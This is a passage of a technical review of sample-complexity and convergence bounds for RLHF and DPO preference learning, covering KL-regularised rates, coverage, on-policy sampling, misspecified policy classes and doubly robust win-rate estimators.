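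Under these assumptions, PPO-style methods therefore also have a 1/n term, like the one in the bound that Nika and colleagues derive for DPO. Their slow term comes from the first-order conversion and has the right order only when β is zero or shrinks as the dataset grows.

Inexact optimisation adds two more terms. Nika and colleagues fit the reward by gradient descent and show that, after t steps, its squared weighted distance from the maximum-likelihood fit is of order (1 − 1/n)^t. They then optimise the policy with a version of natural policy gradient, which rescales each update by the geometry of the features. The resulting policy falls short of the optimum on the estimated objective by an amount of order e^(−t)/β.

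The combined bound on the policy loss includes the term (1 − 1/n)^t, but the exponent should be t/2 because the loss in the first-order bound is proportional to the distance, not its square. With n = 10,000 comparisons, reducing the corrected term to 0.01 takes about 92,000 full passes over the data. The policy step needs about eight updates for the same reduction at β = 0.1, ignoring constants.

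The fast policy step assumes that the feature vectors of all possible responses to all sampled prompts are linearly independent, so the policy needs at least as many features as there are such prompt-response pairs. Language models have far too many possible responses to meet this assumption. Nika and colleagues argue that one can always construct suitable features, which is true for small problems.

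### The fast rate and where it begins

If the data cover the policies between the regularised optimum and the learned policy with constant C, the quadratic lemma of Zhao and colleagues gives a regularised gap of order

C · e^B · log(N/δ) / (βn).

Setting this equal to a target ε gives the number of comparisons:

n of order C · e^B · log(N/δ) / (βε).

The classical argument gives a bound that scales as 1/ε². This bound scales as 1/(βε), which is smaller by a factor of β/ε, or 100 when β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001.

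Zhao and colleagues also prove that on some problems every method needs at least a constant times

log N · min{ 1/(βε), 1/ε² }

comparisons, for β below 1/4 and ε below 1/256. In their hard problem there are M equally likely prompts with two responses each. One response to each prompt is better by c, and the learner has to find out which. There are 2^M possible answers, so log N is proportional to M.

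If c is small, the better response wins a comparison with probability about 1/2 + c/4, so a learner needs on the order of 1/c² labels per prompt to tell the two responses apart, or M/c² in total. With far fewer labels, it gives the better response at most half the time on a constant fraction of the prompts. Its loss on each of those prompts is at least that of an even split, which is given by the same log cosh formula as in Liu's two-response problem. This loss is about c²/(8β) when c is well below β, and about c/2 when c is well above β. Forcing a loss of ε requires c² of order βε in the first case, so the total number of labels is of order M/(βε). In the second case, it requires c of order ε, so the total is of order M/ε². The proof switches between the cases at ε = β/64, where c = β. With 1,000 prompts, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, it shows that every method needs at least 19,500 comparisons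 on some problem.

The switch near ε = β comes from how the regularised optimum π*_β depends on reward differences. When two responses' rewards differ by much less than β, π*_β gives both often, so favouring the worse one changes the policy only slightly. If the difference is much larger than β, π*_β nearly always gives the better response, and a policy that ranks them wrongly loses almost the full difference. Once the data can resolve differences of about β, only small errors in the policy remain to be corrected.

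The smaller of the two expressions determines the order of the lower bound:

| Target gap ε | 1/ε² | 1/(βε) at β = 0.1 | 1/(βε) at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.0001 | 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

At β = 0.01, the KL penalty reduces the amount of data needed only when the target suboptimality ε is below 0.01. For small ε, the upper and lower bounds match in ε, β and log N, but not in the coverage constant or e^B.

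### Why a vanishing penalty brings back the slow rate

The penalty's own cost in true reward can be up to βK, where K is again the average of KL(π_best‖π_ref). A developer who cares only about true reward may therefore need β = ε/(2K) to keep that cost below ε/2. Reaching a regularised gap of ε/2 at this β takes of order

1/(β · ε/2) = 4K/ε²

comparisons, which is the slow rate again. With K = 5 and ε = 0.01, β has to be 0.001 and the count is 200,000, compared with 2,000 for the same regularised gap at β = 0.1. (Both counts omit the factors for coverage, reward range and class size.)

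No other method avoids this in the worst case. As β goes to zero, the regularised gap becomes the unregularised one, and the lower bound becomes log N/ε². The problems that give this rate have two responses whose rewards differ by only a constant times ε, so they don't arise when the best response's reward always exceeds the others by a fixed margin.

### Two-stage sampling

In the bounds so far, poor coverage multiplies the amount of data needed. Zhao and colleagues show that if a developer can collect comparisons twice, coverage only adds a separate term to that amount. The developer first collects n₁ pairs from π_ref, fits a reward r̂₁ to them, and then collects n₂ pairs from π₁, the optimal policy for r̂₁. The final reward r̂ is the maximum-likelihood fit to both batches together, and π̂ is its optimal policy.

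Let D² again be the largest squared error on any response relative to the average squared error on the data. (For comparisons, one first removes the shift that they cannot detect.) The first batch has to make the reward error at most β on every response. Its average squared error is of order e^B log(N/δ)/n₁, so the largest is at most D² times that. Requiring this to be below β² gives

n₁ of order D² · e^B · log(N/δ) / β².

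Because the final fit includes the first batch, the same limit holds for r̂. Every reward on the path from r* to r̂ is then within 2β of r̂₁, again up to a shift. Changing a reward by at most 2β changes exp(reward/β) and the normalising sum by a factor of at most e² each, so no policy on the path makes a response more than e⁴ times as likely as π₁ does.

The second batch therefore covers the policies that matter with a constant of about 55, whatever D² was. The quadratic lemma turns its average squared error, of order e^B log(N/δ)/n₂, into a policy loss, so

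n₂ of order e^B · log(N/δ) / (βε).

D² appears only in n₁, and ε only in n₂. A single batch from π_ref would need D²/(βε) samples, times the same factors. The next table compares the two approaches for D² = 100 and β = 0.1, in units of e^B log(N/δ).

| Target gap ε | Single batch | First stage | Second stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
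| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

The scheme saves nothing until ε is below β. As ε decreases further, the saving grows until it reaches a factor of about D². The size of the first stage grows like 1/β² as β shrinks.

D² can be moderate when the reward class is structured. For example, if the reward is linear in d features, a well-chosen π_ref gives D² of order d. If each response has its own unrelated reward, D² is too large for the first stage to be practical for a language model. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the dependence on coverage can be additive under the KL-ball condition, where their own bound still has C as a multiplicative factor.

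They tested the scheme on a synthetic problem with five responses, a uniform π_ref and rewards linear in ten features. Splitting the comparisons equally between the two stages gave a much smaller regularised gap than taking them all from π_ref. Coverage can explain only part of this, since no policy can make a response more than five times as likely as π_ref does. Another likely reason is that π₁ produces more pairs of good responses. Rewards in this problem can differ by as much as 10, which can make comparisons very one-sided, and comparisons between two good responses are less so and therefore more informative.

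### Comparisons collected during training

A developer can even update the policy after every comparison. The usual measure of loss is then regret, the sum of the regularised gaps of the policies used in rounds 1 to T. Regret grows like √T if the gap in round t falls like 1/√t, but like log T if the gap falls like 1/t. Over a million rounds, 1/√t sums to about 2,000 and 1/t to about 14.

Logarithmic regret also gives a guarantee for a single policy. A policy picked uniformly at random from the T rounds has an expected gap equal to the regret divided by T. This is of order (log T)/T, which is within a log factor of the fast 1/T rate.

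Algorithms for this problem have usually been optimistic, meaning that they add a bonus to the estimated reward of responses whose quality is uncertain, so that the policy tries them. According to Wu and colleagues, an earlier algorithm of this kind has logarithmic regret when the learner observes numerical rewards. But computing a valid bonus for a large reward class can be as hard as computing the widths that pessimistic methods use.

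Wu and colleagues show that the bonus is unnecessary for logarithmic regret. In each round, their method samples one response from the current policy and the other from π_ref, and an annotator compares them. It then refits r̂ by maximum likelihood to all comparisons so far, and takes the optimal policy for r̂ as the next one. They call this greedy sampling because it uses the estimate as it is. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

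regret = O( exp(1/β) · d_E · log(NT/δ) ).

Here d_E is the eluder dimension of the reward class. It is the sum, over the worst possible sequence of comparisons, of the uncertainty left in each comparison given the earlier ones, with each term capped at 1. For linear rewards with d features, d_E is of order d log T, so the regret bound grows as log² T rather than log T.

In an ordinary bandit problem, a greedy learner always picks the response that currently looks best, so after an unlucky start it may never try a better one again. The KL penalty prevents this by keeping every response's probability within a factor of exp(1/β) of its value under π_ref, so the learner explores simply by sampling from its policy.

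This exploration is very slow when β is small. Suppose one response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1/22,027 under π_ref, while all the others have reward 0. At β = 0.1, the regularised optimal policy gives the good response half the time. Until that response appears in a comparison, the data don't constrain its estimated reward. If that estimate is 0, like the others, the current policy is π_ref, and the good response takes about 11,000 comparisons to appear. Each round before that adds 0.069 to the regret, for a total of about 760. An optimistic learner would assume that the unseen response was good and try it almost at once. The exponential factor therefore reflects a real weakness of greedy sampling.

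It also makes the bound weak in practice. Ignoring constants, with an eluder dimension of 10, a million candidate rewards and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below 1 per round after about 630 comparisons at β = 1 and about 7 million at β = 0.1.

In the simulations of Wu and colleagues, greedy sampling performed about as well as optimistic methods, with slightly higher regret in later rounds. The problems had six possible responses, linear rewards and β = 1. The exponential factor is only 2.7 at that β, so the simulations don't test the small values of β at which greedy sampling should do badly.

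Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove the eluder dimension, which can be very large for rich reward classes. For numerical ratings, they prove that greedy sampling has

regret = O( (1/β) · e^(2/β) · log T · log(NT/δ) ),

and they extend the result to Bradley-Terry comparisons. The idea is that any two policies in this family differ by a factor of at most e^(2/β) on every response, since each is within e^(1/β) of π_ref. Every earlier observation is thus worth at least e^(−2/β) observations from the policy whose error matters now. After t rounds the mean squared reward error under that policy is of order e^(2/β) log(NT/δ)/t. The quadratic lemma divides this by β, and summing 1/t over the rounds gives log T.

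The new bound replaces the eluder dimension with a larger exponential factor. Wang and colleagues conclude that greedy sampling has the better guarantee when the KL penalty is strong, and optimism when it is weak. To estimate roughly where the change occurs, suppose the optimistic bound has d_E where the greedy bound has e^(2/β) log T. For a linear reward with 4,096 features, d_E is about 4,096 log T, so the greedy bound is smaller when e^(2/β) is below 4,096, or β is above about 0.24. At β = 0.1, e^(2/β) is about 485 million.

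No method can make regret grow more slowly than logarithmically. Consider one prompt with two responses that are equally likely under π_ref and whose rewards differ by a random amount that is small relative to β. Each comparison carries limited information about this difference, so after t comparisons the average squared error of any estimate is at least about 4/t. Once t is well above 4/β², the data can resolve differences of about β, and the regularised gap is about the squared error divided by 8β, or at least about 1/(2βt). Summing over these later rounds gives regret that grows at least like (log T)/(2β).

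With A responses to the prompt, each one appears in fewer comparisons, and the gap in round t is of order A/(βt). For roughly the first A/β² rounds, the learner is in the slow regime and its regret can grow like √(AT). Regret therefore has the same two regimes as the number of comparisons needed for a target gap, and the regimes meet when the gap per round is about β. A factor of 1/β is unavoidable, but exp(1/β) can be avoided.

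### Responses written in many steps

All these bounds treat a response as one action. Nika and colleagues also analyse responses built up in steps, where the current state and action fully determine the next state. Text generation works this way, since adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. The annotator compares two whole sequences, and the probability of preferring one depends on the difference in their total discounted rewards. The penalty is the KL divergence between the distributions of states and actions visited by the learned policy and the reference policy.

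The two-stage bound still has a penalty term and a term of order Λ_R√(d_R/n), but each response's features are now summed over its steps. The bound as stated omits the slope of the preference curve, which can be tiny for long responses. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the total rewards of two responses can differ by up to 100, and the smallest slope is about e^(−100). With this factor restored, the bound is useless unless total rewards stay within a much narrower range.

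Liu's analysis of regularised reinforcement learning gives the corresponding second-order bound for many steps. In its simulations, the rate changed from slow to fast, which supports the conversion of value errors into policy loss. But Liu's learner is given the rewards and estimates the transitions, whereas in text generation the transitions are known and the reward must be estimated. The simulations therefore don't test how accurately a reward over many steps can be estimated from comparisons.

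## Bounds for methods that fit the policy directly (DPO-style)

A DPO policy π̂ is the exact optimum for its implied reward, r̂ = β log(π̂/π_ref), so the reward error Δ turns into policy loss in the same way as for PPO-style methods. But the DPO loss contains π_ref, so a wrong reference policy distorts the implied reward. The other difference is that the policy class determines which rewards DPO can represent.

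### When the reference policy is an estimate

Developers sometimes have to estimate π_ref, as Rafailov and colleagues did for the Anthropic dialogues. Xu and colleagues bound DPO's loss when an estimate π̂_ref takes the place of π_ref:

unregularised gap = O( exp(−c/β) + (1/β)·√(v/n) + ‖π̂_ref/π_ref − 1‖ ).

Here n is the number of comparisons, v is again the VC index of the policy class, and c is the margin by which the best response to each prompt leads all others. The last term is the root-mean-square relative error of π̂_ref. (For each response, the proof uses either π̂_ref/π_ref or its inverse, whichever is larger.)

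The reference error enters through an identity that holds for any policy π:

β log(π/π̂_ref) = β log(π/π_ref) + β log(π_ref/π̂_ref).

Using the wrong reference π̂_ref instead of the true π_ref shifts the implied reward of every policy by β log(π_ref/π̂_ref). If π̂_ref gives a response half its true probability, the implied reward of that response is β log 2 too high, or 0.069 at β = 0.1. The shift differs between responses, so it does not cancel when two responses are compared.

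1. The policy class contains π*_β. When the loss uses π̂_ref, the implied reward of π*_β differs from r* by β log(π_ref/π̂_ref). Maximum likelihood fits the comparisons at least as well as π*_β does, so the root-mean-square error of r̂ in reward differences is O(√(v/n) + β‖π̂_ref/π_ref − 1‖).
2. The learned policy is proportional to π̂_ref · exp(r̂/β). Changing every reward by at most e changes its probabilities by at most e/β in total. The proof therefore divides the error from step 1 by β, which cancels the β in front of the reference error.
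3. Even with r̂ = r*, the policy would sometimes give an inferior response. Because of the margin, this costs only a multiple of exp(−c/β), like the KL penalty's own cost.

These steps need stronger assumptions than the PPO-style bound from the same theorem. The margin c rules out ties, but two wordings of the same good answer will often tie. Some policy in the class must express the true reward exactly. Both π_ref and π̂_ref must give every possible response a probability of at least ε. The main theorem treats ε as a constant, but the appendix multiplies all three terms by 1/ε, which is at least the number of possible responses. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the gap cannot exceed 1. But with 10,000 comparisons, v = 100, β = 0.109 and only ten responses, the second term is about 9, before including the unknown constant.

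The paper suggests β = (K/c) log n for a constant K, but this should be the reciprocal, β = c/(K log n). The printed β grows with n, so the first term of the bound, exp(−c/β), approaches 1. With the corrected β, the first term is n^(−K) and the second is (K/c) · log n · √(v/n). For c = 0.5, K = 0.5 and n = 10,000, the printed formula gives β = 9.2 and a first term of 0.95, while the corrected one gives β = 0.109 and a first term of 0.01.

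The last term in the bound suggests that a wrong reference policy causes a loss that neither more data nor a smaller β can remove. That comes from step 2, which measures the error in probabilities instead of rewards. The learned policy maximises E[r̂] − β · KL(π‖π̂_ref), so the classical decomposition applies to it:

unregularised gap ≤ E_π_best[r* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r*] + β · E[KL(π_best‖π̂_ref)].

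Under the same coverage assumption, each of the first two terms is at most about 1/ε times the error from step 1, and the KL divergence is at most log(1/ε). Therefore

unregularised gap = O( β log(1/ε) + (1/ε)·√(v/n) + (β/ε)·‖π̂_ref/π_ref − 1‖ ).

This version needs no margin, has no factor of 1/β, and multiplies the reference error by β. If β shrinks as data accumulate and the implied rewards stay bounded, the effect of a wrong reference vanishes.

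The two versions can be far apart. Suppose two responses have rewards 1 and 0, π_ref gives each a probability of 50%, and π̂_ref gives the better one only 10%. The reference term of Xu and colleagues is then 2.9 before it is multiplied by 1/ε. But with unlimited data, β = 0.1 and an unrestricted policy class, DPO gives the better response about 2,400 times as often as the worse one and loses 0.0004 in expected reward.

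The regularised gap behaves similarly. With unlimited data and a policy class that can represent any reward, the learned policy's reward error relative to the true π_ref is β log(π̂_ref/π_ref). The small-error formula then gives a gap of about β/2 times the variance of that log-ratio.

### Policy dimension instead of reward dimension

Nika and colleagues assume that π_ref is known and study log-linear policies,

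π_θ(y|x) ∝ exp(θᵀψ(x,y)),

where ψ is a vector of d_P policy features with length at most 1. For these policies, the KL divergence between π_θ̂ and π_θ* is at most ‖θ̂ − θ*‖², so the regularised gap is at most β‖θ̂ − θ*‖².

The DPO loss is then a logistic regression with weights βθ. The comparisons determine βθ with a squared error of order d_P/n, and hence θ with a squared error of order d_P/(β²n). Multiplying by β gives

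unregularised gap ≤ β · E[KL(π_best‖π_ref)] + O( Λ_P² · d_P/(βn) ),

up to constants that depend on the slope of the preference curve. Λ_P measures how poorly the comparisons cover the policy features, in the same way as Λ_R for reward features. (The theorem as printed has Λ_P, but the proof multiplies by the largest eigenvalue of the inverse covariance matrix, which is Λ_P².) Since Λ_P² is at least of order d_P, the last term is really d_P²/(βn) at best.

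If we treat Λ_P as a constant, lowering β reduces the first term proportionally and increases the second. If K is the average KL divergence of π_best from π_ref, the sum is smallest at β = √(d_P/(Kn)), where it equals 2√(K · d_P/n). With this β, DPO has the slow rate, as PPO-style methods do when the target is true reward.

DPO's bound contains the policy dimension d_P because DPO estimates the policy's weights directly. The theorem holds only if the policy features can express log π_ref and every reward in the class, so the policy needs at least as many independent features as the reward. But a developer who knows π_ref can choose policies of the form π_ref · exp(θᵀφ), where φ are the reward features. The policy and reward dimensions are then equal, and DPO and reward fitting solve the same logistic regression.

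The results table in the paper gives √(d_R/n) for RLHF, where d_R is the number of reward features, and d_P/(βn) for DPO. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO does better when n is much larger than the dimension and RLHF when n is smaller. The table doesn't support this, because the two entries come from different ways of converting an error into a loss. The RLHF entry uses the first-order conversion and the DPO entry the second-order one. PPO-style methods also have a 1/n bound at a fixed β, and the classical decomposition gives DPO a 1/√n bound as well. With equal dimensions d, and ignoring coverage constants, both methods have a regularised gap of order

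min{ √(d/n), d/(βn) }.

The second expression is smaller once n exceeds d/β², which is about 410,000 comparisons for d = 4,096 features and β = 0.1. Nika and colleagues also construct features for which DPO's regularised gap is at least of order d_P/(βn), so DPO cannot improve on this rate in general.

DPO and reward fitting still differ in how fast gradient descent converges. After t full passes over the data, the squared distance between DPO's weights and the best fit is of order (1/β)(1 − β/n)^t. With n = 10,000 and β = 0.1, reducing this to 0.01 takes about 690,000 passes, compared with 92,000 for the same target under the corrected reward-fitting bound. Both are worst-case figures for plain gradient descent.

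The dimensions are more likely to differ when a response consists of many steps. The best next token depends on everything the model may write afterwards, so a simple reward can require a complicated policy. Nika and colleagues extend DPO to this setting by fitting the long-run frequencies of states and actions instead of the policy. They get a term of the same form, with the number of features of those frequencies in place of d_P, and expect RLHF to do better when the reward is much simpler. Their loss requires the reference policy's long-run frequencies, which are hard to compute, so they suggest tuning that part of the loss as a hyperparameter.

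### Responses missing from the data

Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs global coverage, because its loss contains only the probabilities of responses in the data. In the earlier example, π_ref gives a long answer 50% of the time, a short one 49% and a medium-length one 1%, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0.5. If no comparison includes the medium answer, the loss depends only on the ratio of the long and short answers' probabilities. A policy that gives the medium answer 99% of the time therefore fits the data perfectly if it splits the remaining 1% between the other two in the right ratio.

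At β = 1, that policy's implied reward for the medium answer is 8.8 higher than for the long one. A reward model with outputs between 0 and 1 cannot make this mistake, because to fit the comparisons it has to give the long answer a reward of 1 and the short one 0. The medium answer can then at most tie with the long one, and the resulting policy gives the medium answer at most 1.4% of the time. The bounded reward prevents the mistake, and a developer could get the same protection in DPO by restricting the policy class to policies with bounded implied rewards. Nika and colleagues do this by limiting the length of θ.

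Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) object in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that Song and colleagues' counterexample shows only that a bad policy can imply a reward close to the true one, not that DPO would ever return that policy. The objection has some merit, because when many policies minimise the loss, the choice between them depends on the optimiser. But it doesn't give DPO a guarantee, because a theorem that assumes only that DPO finds some minimiser has to allow for the worst one.

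A stronger penalty can remove the need for global coverage. Huang and colleagues, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), add a chi-squared term to the KL penalty. To see what such a term does, let χ²(π) be half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under π_ref, and let the total penalty be β · D(π), with D = χ² + KL. Solving for the optimal policy gives the implied reward

r̂ = β · ( π̂/π_ref + log(π̂/π_ref) ),

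up to a shift for each prompt. The only change to the DPO loss is to use this expression in place of β log(π̂/π_ref). If the implied reward has a range of at most 1, this keeps π̂/π_ref below 1 + 1/β, as the χ² penalty alone does.

The guarantee changes because the new term can absorb the learned policy's reward error. Since π̂ maximises E[r̂] − β · D(π),

unregularised gap ≤ E_π̂[Δ] − E_π_best[Δ] + β · D(π_best) − β · D(π̂).

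Let s be the standard deviation of Δ under π_ref. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of Δ under π̂ exceeds its average under π_ref by at most

s · √(2χ²(π̂)) ≤ β · χ²(π̂) + s²/(2β).

The term β · χ²(π̂) cancels against −β · D(π̂), however far π̂ has moved from the data. Only the best policy's coverage is left. If π_best makes no response more than C times as likely as π_ref does, then

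unregularised gap ≤ s√C + β · D(π_best) + s²/(2β).

D(π_best) is at most 3C/2, so setting β = s/√C gives a gap of at most 3s√C. For a maximum-likelihood fit over N candidate policies whose implied rewards have range B, s is of order √(e^B log(N/δ)/n). The gap therefore shrinks at the slow 1/√n rate under single-policy coverage. DPO cannot guarantee this rate under the same coverage condition with the KL penalty alone.

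A KL penalty cannot offset the error in this way, because a policy can have a small KL divergence and still make a very rare response vastly more likely. However, the chi-squared version needs a different realisability assumption, namely that the policy class contains the optimum for the combined penalty instead of π*_β.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, build pessimism into DPO more directly. They fit a first policy to some of the labelled comparisons and use the rest to construct a set of plausible reward differences for each pair of responses. They then train the final policy on further, unlabelled pairs to maximise the worst-case expected log-likelihood over these sets. They prove that one part of the regularised gap falls in inverse proportion to the number of unlabelled pairs, but that the sets can cause a bias that more unlabelled pairs do not remove.

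The bias is clear when a prompt has only two responses. The method first predicts which outcomes of the comparison are likely. If both are likely, every reward difference counts as plausible, and the worst-case optimum is a difference of 0. If only one is likely, the plausible reward differences are those that give that outcome at least a fixed probability, and the optimum is the smallest of them. With a threshold of 80%, this is 1.39, so a fully flexible policy learns a difference of 1.39, 0 or −1.39, whatever the true difference is. In a test with Qwen3-8B, the method predicted 66.6% of pairwise preferences correctly, compared with 66.5% for ordinary DPO.

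### Fixed comparisons and fresh ones

A developer can collect new comparisons from the policy as it improves, instead of changing the penalty. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares this with training on a fixed dataset. The policies it studies have the form π_ref · exp(θᵀφ), and the regularised optimum has weights θ* of size at most R. If rewards have a fixed range, R is of order 1/β.

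Here, a policy covers π*_β with constant C if, in every direction, the variance of the features under π*_β is at most C times their variance under that policy. For a policy whose parameter is at distance r from θ*, the smallest such C is at most e^(2r) and can be far smaller.

Their lower bound for fixed data uses one prompt with d responses. The possible optimal policies are all close to uniform, but π_ref gives one response almost all the time and each of the others with a probability of about e^(−R). For any method trained on n comparisons from π_ref, there is a case in which

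E[KL(π*_β‖π̂)] is at least of order min{ C/n, 1/d² }, with C of order e^R.

This lower bound for DPO also applies to a two-stage method trained on the same comparisons, because the rare responses hardly ever appear in that data.

In each round of on-policy DPO, the current policy generates n pairs, annotators label them, and DPO fits a new policy to this batch alone, still with the original π_ref in the loss. The squared error after a round is proportional to C/n, where C now describes how well the current policy covers the optimal policy. A more accurate policy has better coverage, so the next batch of the same size is more informative.

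The table below illustrates this with the crude limit C = e^(2r), a starting distance of 5, and a batch size chosen to halve the distance in the first round.

| Round | Distance from θ* before | Coverage constant | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,026 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 148 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 1.04 | 0.017 |

Drawing all four batches of comparisons from π_ref at once would reduce the distance only to 1.25. Reaching 0.017 that way would take about 21,000 batches.

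To bring the distance below ε, Kim and colleagues show that on-policy DPO needs a total of order

max{ R²/ε², C · log(R/ε) }

comparisons, up to logarithmic factors and with dimension treated separately, while fixed data can require C/ε². With R = 10, C = e^10 and ε = 0.1, these are about 100,000 and 2.2 million. The 1/ε² here is not the slow rate. The KL divergence is at most the squared distance, so both methods have the fast rate in the regularised gap. The saving comes from C, which multiplies the whole sample size for fixed data but only a logarithm for fresh data. The two-stage sampling scheme of Zhao and colleagues saves data for the same reason.

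Even with fresh data, the first batch still comes from π_ref and must contain on the order of C comparisons, where C may be exponential in 1/β. The theorem also assumes that π*_β lies in the policy class, that π*_β itself varies in every feature direction, and that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

Kim and colleagues propose a second method that avoids the dependence on C. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to make the features as informative as possible. The method needs only two rounds, each with on the order of d · R²/ε² comparisons, where d is the number of features. However, computing the fixed distribution requires optimising over all possible responses to every prompt, which is infeasible for a language model.

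### When the policy class cannot express the reward

All the guarantees so far assume that some policy in the class implies the true reward, or nearly does. Gopalan and colleagues analyse DPO when this assumption fails. They show that, with unlimited data, DPO selects the implied reward whose preference probabilities are closest to the true ones, measured by a KL divergence for each pair and weighted by how often annotators compared that pair. These weights determine which errors DPO makes unless the true reward is available, in which case they have no effect.

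Their counterexample has one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The reference policy gives each a third of the time. The policy class has a single parameter θ, with

π_θ(A) ∝ e^(−θ), π_θ(B) ∝ e^θ, π_θ(C) ∝ 1.

The implied rewards are −βθ, βθ and 0, up to a shift. The true rewards don't fit this pattern, because A and B are both better than C, but in this class raising the implied reward of one lowers that of the other.

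Suppose nearly all comparisons are between B and C. B's true reward is higher by 1, so DPO sets βθ = 1. This fits the common comparison perfectly, but it also lowers the implied reward of A, the best response, to −1 and ranks it last. At β = 1, the probability of A falls from 33% to 9%, and the expected true reward falls from 2 to 1.85. This happens even with infinitely many labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model and an exact optimiser.

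| Policy at β = 1 | Chance of A | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between B and C | 9% | 1.85 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally common | 48% | 2.17 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between A and B | 51% | 2.20 |
| Best policy in the class for the KL-regularised objective | 67% | 2.42 |

A two-stage method that had learned r* exactly would find the policy in the last row. Its true reward could not be lower than π_ref's, because π_ref is in the class and has zero KL penalty. π_ref gives each response probability 1/3, so poor coverage cannot explain the loss in the second row. Global coverage is therefore not sufficient for DPO. The example is consistent with guarantees that also assume realisability, because it violates that assumption.

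The failure depends on which pairs annotators see. If the two pairs that include A are equally common, true reward falls below that of π_ref only when more than about 65% of all comparisons are between B and C. In the basic setting, π_ref generates both responses independently, so all three pairs would be equally common and DPO would improve on π_ref. More generally, when reward differences are small and β is large, DPO on pairs from π_ref fits the reward by least squares under π_ref, which gives the same policy as optimising the true reward within the class. The risk is greater when the pairs come from other models or someone has selected them, as often happens in practice.

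The remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable quantity δ(x,y) to each implied reward during training and discards it afterwards. To stop δ from taking over the whole fit, they require

E_π_ref[ δ(x,y) · ∇log π_θ(y|x) ] = 0, with the gradient taken at π_ref.

A reward that satisfies this condition has no first-order effect on which policy in the class is best, so δ can account for the part of r* that the class cannot use. In the example, the condition requires δ to be the same for A and B. Relative to C, the true rewards of A and B are 2 and 1. AuxDPO fits them exactly, with δ = 1.5 for both and implied rewards of 0.5 and −0.5. It therefore learns θ = −1/(2β), regardless of which pairs are most common. For large β this is the best policy in the class. At β = 1 it scores 2.20, short of 2.42, because the argument relies on a linear approximation of the policy near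 π_ref.

Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. After training on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When trained on part of MMLU-Pro itself, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

The theory does not fully explain these gains. In practice, AuxDPO has one δ for each of the 2n responses in the data and replaces the exact condition with a penalty. A language model usually has far more than 2n parameters, so the gradients for these responses can be linearly independent. In that case, only δ = 0 satisfies the condition, and a strict penalty would turn AuxDPO back into DPO. Any improvement then depends on the penalty being loose enough to allow some violation of the condition.

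A mismatch can also make DPO return the reference policy unchanged. According to Gopalan and colleagues, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi et al., 2025) gives such an example with symmetric rewards and log-linear policies. The same happens in the one-parameter class above if A and B both have a reward of 1, C has a reward of 0, and all pairs are equally common. Comparisons with C push θ equally hard in both directions, so DPO returns π_ref, which has an expected reward of 0.67. At β = 0.1, a two-stage method with the correct reward would choose A or B almost every time and have an expected reward above 0.9999.

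DPO has the advantage when the reward model is restricted and the policy class is not. Suppose the reward model can only express rewards of the form −a, a and 0. In the original example, a two-stage method trained mostly on comparisons between B and C would then rank A last, while DPO would recover the true reward differences as long as every pair appeared in the data.

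## Bounds for doubly robust methods

A PPO-style method goes wrong when its reward model is wrong, and DPO can go wrong when its estimate of the reference policy is wrong. A doubly robust method combines a preference model with an estimate of the reference policy so that only one of the two has to be right.

Statisticians developed doubly robust estimation to measure the effects of treatments. Suppose doctors gave a new drug mostly to healthier patients, and we want to know how all patients would have fared on it. We could fit a model to predict each patient's outcome on the drug and average the predictions, but the average will be wrong if the model is wrong. Or we could average the outcomes of the patients who got the drug, weighting each by one over the probability of getting it, so that one sick patient who got the drug stands in for many who did not. This fails if the probabilities are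 wrong, and it is very noisy if some are close to zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the two failures as complementary. A doubly robust estimator starts with the model's average prediction and adds the weighted average of the model's errors on treated patients. If the model is right, its errors average to zero, and if the probabilities are right, the weighted errors cancel the model's bias.

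With language models, the prompt corresponds to the patient, the response to the treatment and π_ref to the treatment probabilities.

### Three estimates of a win rate

Xu and colleagues apply this to the probability that a policy's response beats one from the reference policy:

W(π) = E[ g*(x,y,y') ], with y from π and y' from π_ref.

g*(x,y,y') is the probability that an annotator prefers y to y'. It need not follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the preferences it describes may be cyclic. The only restriction is that g*(x,y',y) = 1 − g*(x,y,y'), so W(π_ref) is 1/2.

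The data are n comparisons (x, y₁, y₂, z), where z = 1 if y₁ was preferred. Both responses are drawn from the reference policy π_ref, so a new response can be compared with either. Let ĝ be a fitted preference model, π̂_ref an estimate of π_ref, and w(y) = π(y|x)/π̂_ref(y|x) the importance weight of response y.

The direct estimator samples responses y from π and averages the predicted chance of beating the recorded ones:

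½ [ ĝ(x,y,y₁) + ĝ(x,y,y₂) ].

The importance-weighted estimator needs no preference model. It averages the recorded wins, counting each in proportion to how much more often π gives the winning response than the reference does:

½ [ w(y₁)·z + w(y₂)·(1 − z) ].

The doubly robust estimator is the direct estimate plus the average of

½ [ w(y₁) − w(y₂) ] · [ z − ĝ(x,y₁,y₂) ].

The last bracket is the residual, the part of the annotator's choice that ĝ failed to predict.

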